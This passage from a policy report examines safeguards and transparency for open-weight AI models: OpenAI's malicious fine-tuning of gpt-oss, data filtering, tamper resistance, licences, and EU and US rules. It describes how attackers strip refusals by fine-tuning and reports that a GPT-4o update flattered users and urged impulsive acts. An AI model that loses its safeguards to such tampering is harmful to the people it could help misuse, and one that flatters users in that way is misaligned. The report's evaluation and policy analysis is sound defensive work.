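| Ways to trace the model and its derivatives | None |

Some of the six mentions were only a sentence or two, and some concerned safety fine-tuning rather than the original training data. Casper and colleagues also caution that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. This is plausible for data filtering, which companies may treat as a trade secret, but less so for tampering tests, because a developer with a reassuring result would have good reason to publish it.

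Developers have little incentive to run these tests. They cost money, there is no standard procedure, and a developer that gets a bad result must either delay the model or publish evidence that it is easy to misuse. Casper and colleagues found none of the five safeguards in the documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Z.AI has now helped write a framework that recommends responding to signs of dangerous ability earlier in open models than in closed ones, because developers of open models can't rely on controls after release. Z.AI's next few model cards will be better evidence than the framework of whether its practice has changed.

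The Swiss national model is an encouraging exception. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers test each release candidate alongside a copy whose refusals they have removed. They do this when they assume a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with weapons, disinformation or child sexual abuse. If the altered copy can't help either, the model's safety in that area doesn't depend on its refusals. The tests cover English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Three outside organisations get early access, including the Swiss government's laboratory for chemical and biological threats. The safety lead then recommends whether to release the model.

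A publicly funded project can run this kind of test, and other developers could copy it. But it measures only information already in the model. An attacker could also train the model on new material, a possibility OpenAI examined.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger of the two models. Wallace and colleagues thought the usual test, which counts how often a model refuses harmful requests, was seriously flawed because it covers only the version the developer releases.

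They asked whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b up to OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also asked whether releasing the model would make open models as a group much more capable in biology than they already were.

OpenAI's researchers modified copies of the model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy to stop refusing requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while its general abilities stayed about the same. They trained a second copy, with access to web search, to be as capable as possible in biology, and a third to be as capable as possible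 in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these copies.

For the first question, the researchers mainly compared against o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For the second, they used three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | Above the expert baseline |
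| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point above o3 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Below experts and o3 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3, with a gain too small to distinguish from chance |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No success without help, for any model |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long written questions because it refused to answer them. A tester who counted refusals would have given it a perfect mark for safety, even though the fine-tuned copy outscored experts on the same questions. Some of the improvement came from the extra training, but this contrast is the best argument for testing altered copies as well as the original.

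Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need hundreds of attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

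OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss did not reach the High level, and that the release would add little to the biological abilities of existing open models. If anything, the comparison overstated what gpt-oss would add, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other models and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

The second conclusion depended on timing. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss for OpenAI and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available for comparison at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still working on the study, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished the study before those releases, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

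Any argument that a model adds little to what is already available has a weakness, because small increases in risk can add up. Every developer can find only a small difference between its model and the last one, but after ten such releases open models may have become very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise developers to consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

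The 2025 study's reassuring results on hacking are also out of date and don't show what an attacker could do with today's open models. Kimi K3 succeeded in the British and American institutes' simulated attack, although the results aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used a different exercise. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. A developer of open models therefore has perhaps half a year to prepare after a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold.

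### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and a new test of that skill with questions that are not on the internet.

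In its own account, METR (2025) said its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it considers all the evidence together and also sets internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. It did not share those thresholds or the reasons for them.

The missing criteria matter because o3, the model that gpt-oss had to stay below, was close to the limit. METR notes that o3 had scored above experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, in which the model has to find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it provided a signal the other tests did not. Both positions are reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how much the verdict on gpt-oss depended on this test.

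OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider an attacker with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for honest purposes and then releases the new weights, which others could misuse.

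METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to show OpenAI its account before publishing it. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

The study still has value, since METR saw unpublished details of the training data and records of the tests, and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations. But outside readers can trust the study's measurements more than its conclusion that the model falls below the threshold, because nobody outside OpenAI has seen that threshold.

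### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which should be harder than undoing its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and others tested this idea for biological threats. They report that filtering greatly reduced what the models knew about the subject, and that the models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, so the extra computing is not a good reason to skip it. Filtering also discarded many harmless documents, which could matter to anyone who wants to use the model for medicine.

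OpenAI had a much less encouraging result when it filtered harmful biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same reduction. They trained both models to stop refusing and gave them the same biology tests. Gpt-oss did about as well as would be expected if its biology data had not been reduced.

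The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model trained on half as much text about a subject may still have plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues suggest that the success of filtering depends on how it is done, but they can't say which details matter because developers rarely disclose how much they removed. OpenAI's researchers saw a possible advantage in their result. If halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by training the model on more of it.

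Filtering seems to work best on a whole field of technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that it gave less durable protection on narrow scientific topics, and on general tendencies such as writing toxic comments or complying with harmful requests. Filtering out hacking knowledge is particularly awkward because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Removing it all would make a model safer but also much worse at finding and fixing security holes.

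In *Deep Ignorance*, a filtered model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a text containing the information. Many people now use open models as agents that search the web, so an agent may be able to find what the developer filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues think that a model ignorant of the subject might search less effectively than an expert one, as is true of people, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

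### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model after its main training. Some use unlearning, which is meant to remove the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Others simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and reward the model for staying safe.

Defences against harmful fine-tuning have done much worse in outside tests than in their inventors' own. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the models, the best defences lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and standard safety training and unlearning often failed within dozens. The UK AI Security Institute similarly reports that people can undo current defences in minutes.

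One reason for the difference is that a method's inventors tend to train the model against a narrow range of attacks, and it may fail against other kinds. Methods that survived repeated fine-tuning usually made the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. Few developers would accept that, because it makes the model worse for every honest user.

| Protection | How long it lasted under hostile fine-tuning | Who measured it | Main drawback |
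|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training or unlearning | Often dozens of steps | Outside researchers | Leaves much of the knowledge recoverable |
| Training to resist tampering | At best, several hundred steps | Outside researchers | Can damage general ability |
| Filtering biological data | Thousands of steps | The method's own developers | The model can still use information it is given |

Filtering looks much stronger, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The figure for filtering comes from the team that developed it, and several members of that team also wrote the review by Casper and colleagues. Outside attacks greatly reduced the figures for tamper-resistant training and might do the same for filtering. It is still reasonable to expect filtering to last longer, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than uncover it.

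Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that on some models they take minutes and cost very little. Finding good training material might be harder, but they consider it unclear how much that would slow an attacker down.

Developers don't appear to be using tamper-resistant training yet. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight leading companies in November 2025. Seven had released the weights of at least one model, and the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of those models. That is understandable while the methods are so weak, but it also means nobody knows how the methods would perform in a widely used model.

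*TamperBench* (2026), a free toolkit, should at least make the claims easier to compare. It applies a standard set of changes to a model, some harmless and some hostile, and measures how safe the model remains. Developers could run it before release, and outsiders could run it on any model with public weights. The harmless changes are more useful to most companies, which are far more likely to weaken a model by accident than on purpose.

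### What a model card could tell a fine-tuner

Developers cannot test every model that other people build from theirs, but they can tell those people what to check. The safety card that Chae and colleagues proposed already includes a request that people who change a model repeat the safety tests. A small company with one engineer on the project also needs to know which tests matter most for the change it made.

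The most useful addition would be to state what each safety result depends on. A model may fail to help with a biological weapon because it learned to refuse, because it lacks the knowledge, or because a separate filter blocked the request. Each of these protections fails after different changes, so a developer could include a table like this one:

| Change to the model or product | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
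|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary business data | Refusals | Harmful requests, including some that the original refused only sometimes |
| Fine-tuning on biology, chemistry or computer security | Refusals and limits on ability | The same requests, and tests of dangerous ability in that subject |
| Compressing or merging models | Possibly any result | A sample from every safety test |
| Adding web search or other tools | Protection from filtered training data, and refusals | Whole tasks with the tools switched on |
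| Removing or replacing a filter | Every result that relied on the filter | The finished product |

In Arena's tests, models complied far more often when they began by using a tool than when they began by writing a reply. A company that turns a chatbot into an agent may therefore have more to retest than one that fine-tunes it lightly, even though turning it into an agent doesn't change the weights.

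The developer could also fine-tune a few copies on common, harmless datasets and publish how much the compliance rate changed. If it rose from 5% to 7% on one dataset and to 20% on another, fine-tuners would know the safeguards were fragile and might choose a different model. This would be much cheaper than OpenAI's study and relevant to many more users.

Finally, the card should give the overall percentage and link to the test requests and the original model's answer to each one. Suppose the developer publishes 500 harmful requests, and the original model complied with 25. The bank sends the same requests to its fine-tuned version, which complies with 45. The new version complies with 30 requests that the original refused, and refuses 10 that the original complied with. The increase is 20 requests, with a standard error of about √(30 + 10), or 6.3, and a margin of error of about 12. The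 fine-tuning has almost certainly made the model refuse less often, by between 1.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

The bank's engineer can then read the 30 new failures. If they all concern insults, the bank may decide that its existing filter is enough. If several concern fraud, the bank has a good reason to change the training data and try again before any customer uses the model.

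## Which disclosures and limits on use are legally binding?

To compare the two models answer by answer, the bank's engineer needs the original developer to publish its test requests and results, which in most cases no law requires. A model card only gives information, and an acceptable use policy has legal force only if it is part of a licence or contract that binds the user. Laws apply whether or not anyone agreed to them, but the main AI disclosure laws cover few open models.

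Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 85% had an explicit licence but only 21.2% had a use policy. Permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with a model, covered 61.4%.

### What Apache 2.0 allows

The most common licence, Apache 2.0, covered 223 of the 500 models. It lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, but none of these conditions limits what the model is used for. Chae and colleagues argue that a developer cannot forbid a use, such as surveillance, in a separate document, because the licence has already permitted it.

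Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and most have an Apache licence. Alibaba also has a usage policy on its website, but the model cards don't mention it. If a company built a product on Qwen that the policy forbids, Alibaba would have to argue that the company was bound by a document that it had never seen and that contradicts the licence.

Apache 2.0 lets people who modify a model attach extra terms to their own version. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model for medicine could forbid insurers from using its version, but an insurer could still download the original and fine-tune that.

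Some developers write the policy into the licence. Meta does this for Llama, and so do developers who use the Responsible AI Licences, a family of licences that list forbidden uses. Such customised licences covered 17.8% of the models. They avoid the contradiction, but people can lose track of the terms as they adapt the model. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's answers, come under both the permissive MIT licence and the licence of whichever model DeepSeek started from. A company that notices only the MIT licence on a Llama-based model could break Llama's terms without knowing it.

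### Why enforcement is doubtful

Ordinary open-source licences rely on copyright. Copying code without permission is infringement, so people who break the licence's conditions lose their permission and the owner can sue them. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning in 2008, in a dispute over software for model railways.

Developers may not be able to use copyright to enforce licence conditions on model weights. American copyright requires a human author, and a computer sets the weights during training. Chae and colleagues note that no court has settled the question, but they think copyright protection is unlikely. Without it, people who copy the weights don't need the developer's permission, so breaking the licence's conditions would not be copyright infringement.

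The developer would then have to rely on contract law, and a contract generally binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "I agree" on Meta's download form probably did, but someone who got a compressed copy from a volunteer's repository may not have. American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In 2014, for example, one refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to terms linked at the bottom of the bookseller's web pages.

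The developer also has to find out about the violation. OpenAI can see what its customers ask a closed model, but Meta can't see what a company does with Llama on its own servers. The company may also be in a country where suing would be slow and expensive.

Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits alone won't work. They suggest that repositories make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, take reports of misuse, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. A repository can take these steps without waiting for a court, though removal affects only the copy on its own site.

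They also propose a version of Apache 2.0 for models, with a use policy attached and a model card in place of the copyright notice. Apache already requires people who redistribute a work to keep its notices, so the new licence would presumably require them to keep the card. That seems the most useful part of the proposal, because it addresses the loss of documentation from one generation of models to the next. But the licence would be no easier to enforce than others.

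### The case against limits on use

The Open Source Initiative objects to limits on use partly on principle, since its definition of open source requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. There are also fairly strong practical objections.

A use policy lets a private company set rules for everyone who builds on its model. Chae and colleagues cite research by Kevin Klyman, who found that developers forbid widely different uses and reveal little about enforcement. On this view, a restriction is justified only if it is clear, predictable and proportionate, and if people widely agree that the conduct is wrong. A ban on making nerve gas easily meets that standard, but a political campaign subject to a ban on "misinformation" would have to guess what it may publish.

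Use policies also mainly burden the people who obey them. A hospital will pay a lawyer to read a policy that a criminal gang will ignore, and a product that uses five models may be subject to five different policies. Broad bans can obstruct legitimate work too. Taken literally, a ban on writing malware would stop a security company from reproducing an attack to fix the flaw.

Developers can also use restrictions to protect their business. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which does more to hinder Meta's competitors than to protect the public. A House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese models (2026) describes new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

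Chae and colleagues reply that explicit rules make it clearer to researchers what they may do, and that stricter laws may follow if developers don't regulate themselves. Limits on use probably influence companies with a reputation to protect and a legal department, but they add little protection against serious crimes, which are already illegal. They are more useful for uses that are legal but risky, such as letting a model reject benefit claims without human review. A short list of such uses in the licence would probably achieve more than a long policy on a website.

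### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of the contents of a model card compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, these rules have applied to companies that put general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) on the European market, wherever the companies are based. How the rules apply depends on the model's licence and size.

| Duty | Open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
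|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

"Open-source" has a looser meaning here than in the Open Source Initiative's definition. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but can keep the training code secret. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit the number of users, so Llama does not qualify, though gpt-oss appears to. A developer can therefore lose the exemption by adding a restriction to its licence.

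The exemption rests on the idea that open release already provides a good deal of transparency. Anyone can examine an open model's architecture, but release reveals little about how the data was filtered or which safety tests the model failed. Companies that build on the model therefore lose their right to information where they may need it most.

The public summary of training data partly makes up for this. Developers use the Commission's template to name their main datasets and the websites from which they collected the most text. An outsider could learn from it that a model was trained heavily on a medical forum, for example, but probably not whether a particular test question was in the data.

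The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause harm on a very large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below this threshold. The open-source exemption does not apply to models classed as posing systemic risk.

Developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's design, licence, intended uses, training process and data, and the computing power and energy used. Chae and colleagues say it is meant to function as a model card, but developers don't have to publish any of it. They give parts of it to regulators and to companies that build on the model. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but still has to comply with the Act.

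The Commission gained the power under the Act to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so they don't yet have to provide the required documentation for some widely used models, including Llama 4.

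Most fine-tuners have no duties under these rules. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. Fine-tuning on the bank's 20,000 customer questions would take far less. But Cursor said that only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot and would probably count as a provider in the EU, with duties covering its own changes.

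### Which models reach the thresholds

A common estimate of the computing used to train a model is six times the number of weights it uses for each token (a short piece of text), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. The estimates below apply this formula to the developers' published figures, for comparison with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and California's of 10²⁶.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Share of the EU threshold | Share of California's threshold |
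|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 12% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 30% | 3% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 63% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 379% | 38% |

Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only a small part of them for each token, which makes it much cheaper to train. It was one of the best open models when it came out in July 2025, yet its training used less than a tenth of the computing that went into Llama 3.1 405B from the year before. That estimate leaves out the later training that rewards a model for good answers, and newer Kimi models may have used far more computing. Still, a computing threshold is a poor measure of a model's capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of training.

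OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is probably below both thresholds too. OpenAI reported that training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is less than 10²⁵ calculations even at the chip's full speed for 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI's detailed model card and its tests of copies fine-tuned for harm were therefore largely voluntary.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a short report when it releases the model. The report must cover the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on use, and a model card that contains this information is enough. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators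 in them. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not require an independent audit. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the payments news site The Paypers, it also applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

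Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027 but goes further on verification. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This could be an improvement, since outsiders can repeat hardly any of the risk tests that large companies publish. An auditor with access to a company's records could at least check whether the company ran the tests it described.

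All three laws mainly concern extreme dangers. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A company can comply without disclosing how often its model gives bad medical advice or whether it works worse for some groups of people.

Many developers of open models are also outside these laws. The Allen Institute and the Swiss consortium train models far below California's computing threshold, and volunteers who compress or fine-tune models use tiny amounts by comparison. Meta, Amazon and OpenAI have enough revenue, but a particular open model may be too small. California's definition of a developer doesn't depend on where the company is, so it could cover Moonshot or DeepSeek, but the state has little power over a Chinese company with no staff or property there.

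### Washington's exemption for open models

In a 2024 report, the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, recommended that the government encourage audits and transparency for AI models and, if appropriate, require them. Federal policy has since relied more on voluntary cooperation. The Trump administration's AI plan called for open models to be freely available worldwide, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025).

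In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. White House staff presented the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the developer has to restrict its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. The framework specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

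Other journalists confirmed the exemption. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cited two sources, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three. But a day after the meeting, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told the companies they might add open-weight models later.

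All these journalists relied on anonymous sources because the administration did not publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the June order allows officials to classify the tests that determine which models are covered, and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is hard to see why the public can't read the rules, though there may be good reasons to hide the test questions.

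Reuters' wording suggests that the government would not test open models at all, but the other reports refer only to the new voluntary reviews. CAISI, the government's testing centre, published its assessment of Kimi K3 less than two weeks before the meeting, while the weights were still private.

The exemption makes some sense for Chinese models, because their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American security review. The policy consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The exemption is harder to justify for American developers such as Nvidia and Amazon, who might well cooperate. The weeks before an open model's release are the only time its developer can still withhold the weights if a test goes badly. The best argument for exempting American developers is that a 30-day review would slow them down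 while their Chinese competitors released models freely.

The government has considered other ways to deal with Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists an order that would let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another option was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. But Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is already on that list, and its weights are still publicly available.

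### The House chairmen's report

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want stronger measures. They published their findings on 20 November 2026 and announced them in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). During a seven-month investigation, their committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

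The chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used, but that much of this use was hard to track. They compare the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They think AI will be harder to deal with, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Cursor, for example, released Composer 2 without telling customers that it was built on a Chinese open-weight model.

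One group of recommendations in the report is titled "Know What Is Running", and another concerns building American alternatives. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of this is binding unless Congress or a federal agency acts on it. In September, Congress had advanced a separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

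Chinese models raise serious security concerns. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a NIST finding that a Zhipu model had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model released so far. But a rule based on a model's nationality is a crude substitute for testing it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, came second in Arena's safety ranking. An American model can also have weak safeguards, and a ban on Chinese models would not require its developer to disclose those weaknesses.

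A ban would also depend on documentation that often doesn't exist. Unless every supplier kept an AI bill of materials, a federal contractor that suspected a model was a renamed derivative of a Chinese one might have to compare the model's weights with those of known Chinese models.

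## Can transparency prevent harm once a model's weights are public?

Transparency can help careful people avoid causing harm, but it does little to stop someone who wants to cause it. Published information prevents harm only if someone reads it, can judge what it means, has the power to act on it, and acts in a way that reduces harm.

Suppose a tester reports that a model complies with one in five requests for help with fraud. A bank's engineer reads the report, recognises that the rate is high and picks another model, so the bank's chatbot gives fraudsters less help. If any of these five steps fails, the testing makes no difference. Even if each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

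Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, object more generally that people who can see a system do not necessarily know how it works and cannot necessarily govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they list is that it can be disconnected from power. Exposing a fault changes nothing if nobody can make the responsible people fix it. Kemper and Kolkman (2018), in *Transparent to whom?*, add that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question it.

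Both papers are about algorithms in general. The gap between inspecting a model and controlling it is especially wide for open-weight models, because anyone can examine the weights but no one controls all the copies. How much this gap matters depends on the reader.

| Reader | Reads the information? | Can judge it? | Power after release | Harm the reader can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company choosing a model | Sometimes | If it has skilled staff | Reject the model, or change and restrict its own copy | Harm through its own products |
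| Regulator | Usually, for leading models | Yes, but often late | Warn people, and penalise companies within its reach | Harm by companies that obey, and attacks that defenders can block |
| Original developer | Knows most of it already | Better than anyone | Publish a warning or a new version | Harm by users who choose to update |
| Person who intends harm | If it is useful | Often | Complete control of their own copy | None |

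### A company choosing a model

Transparency works best for a company that is choosing a model and wants to use it safely. The company can reject the model, test it further or limit what it may do. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in a sandbox. The company controls both, so it can act on a bad test result without the developer's help.

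Often there is no test result to act on. In its card for *GLM-5.3* (2026), a leading Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai advertises scores on three hacking benchmarks and notes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", but gives no results on how often the model refuses harmful requests. The problem also occurs in the United States, where Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers, and found almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data.

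A company that rejects a model protects only its own customers, since its competitors can still use the same weights. Chae and colleagues conceded that nobody has measured whether better documentation reduces misuse. The argument that documentation helps prevent harm rests mostly on common sense, though it is probably right for an honest company with a competent engineer.

### A regulator

Government testers can judge a model better than most companies can, but they often finish too late to affect its release. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. The British and American institutes reported on Kimi K3 while its weights were still private, but neither had the power to make a Chinese company delay a release.

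A regulator can fine a company or restrict its sales, which matters to a developer with customers in the regulator's country, but the regulator can't remove a model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

A late assessment can still prevent harm by helping potential targets defend themselves. Open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills, which gives defenders some time to prepare, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the gap had shrunk since 2025, when it was mostly six to ten months. If a hospital repairs its software before open models catch up, it is safer whichever model an attacker uses, even if no one can control that model.

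### What the developer gives up

The developer knows more about a model than anyone else, but loses most of its control over the model once it publishes the weights. It can no longer recall copies, see how people use them or make anyone install an update.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows why it matters that a developer can monitor and change a model after release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. It monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

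If someone found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI would not be able to see how often it occurred in other companies' products. It could publish corrected weights, but each company would have to hear about them, download them, repeat its own fine-tuning and test the result. A company whose customers enjoyed the flattery could keep the old version. Tse and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, while a fix for an open model works only if people choose to adopt it.

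OpenAI acknowledged in the model card for gpt-oss that it could not add protections or revoke access if attackers fine-tuned the released models to cause harm. A use policy adds little protection because it is so difficult to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

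The developer can still correct the model card, warn known users and ask repositories for help. These steps are worth taking, but they all depend on someone else's cooperation.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Model cards may help people who intend harm. They can use hacking benchmark scores to choose which model to download, and they then have complete control over their copy. In August 2026, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The attack is evidence that attackers use open models, but not that published test results helped them choose one.

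Research on safeguards helps attackers more directly. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that direct access to open weights let researchers discover how shallow refusal training is. Developers need to know this to build better protection, but others can use it to remove refusals. Thousands of public models have had their safeguards disabled, which suggests that many people have done so.

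Security researchers usally tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish the details after it has had time to fix it. This practice works less well for an open model because no fix will reach every copy, but a delay still gives companies time to add a filter or repair their own versions. A sensible compromise is to publish the failure rate and the kinds of request involved immediately, but share the method only with developers and trusted researchers. The drawback is that other people can't repeat the test.

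Hiding all safety results would be a poor way to stop attackers. Someone who has the weights can test the model directly, and probably learns more in an afternoon than from its model card. Hiding the results would hurt the bank's engineer much more, because they may have only an hour to compare five models.

### Can a good model card create false confidence?

Good test results can mislead even the people who built the model. Before OpenAI launched the faulty GPT-4o update, its tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for excessive flattery. The company gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

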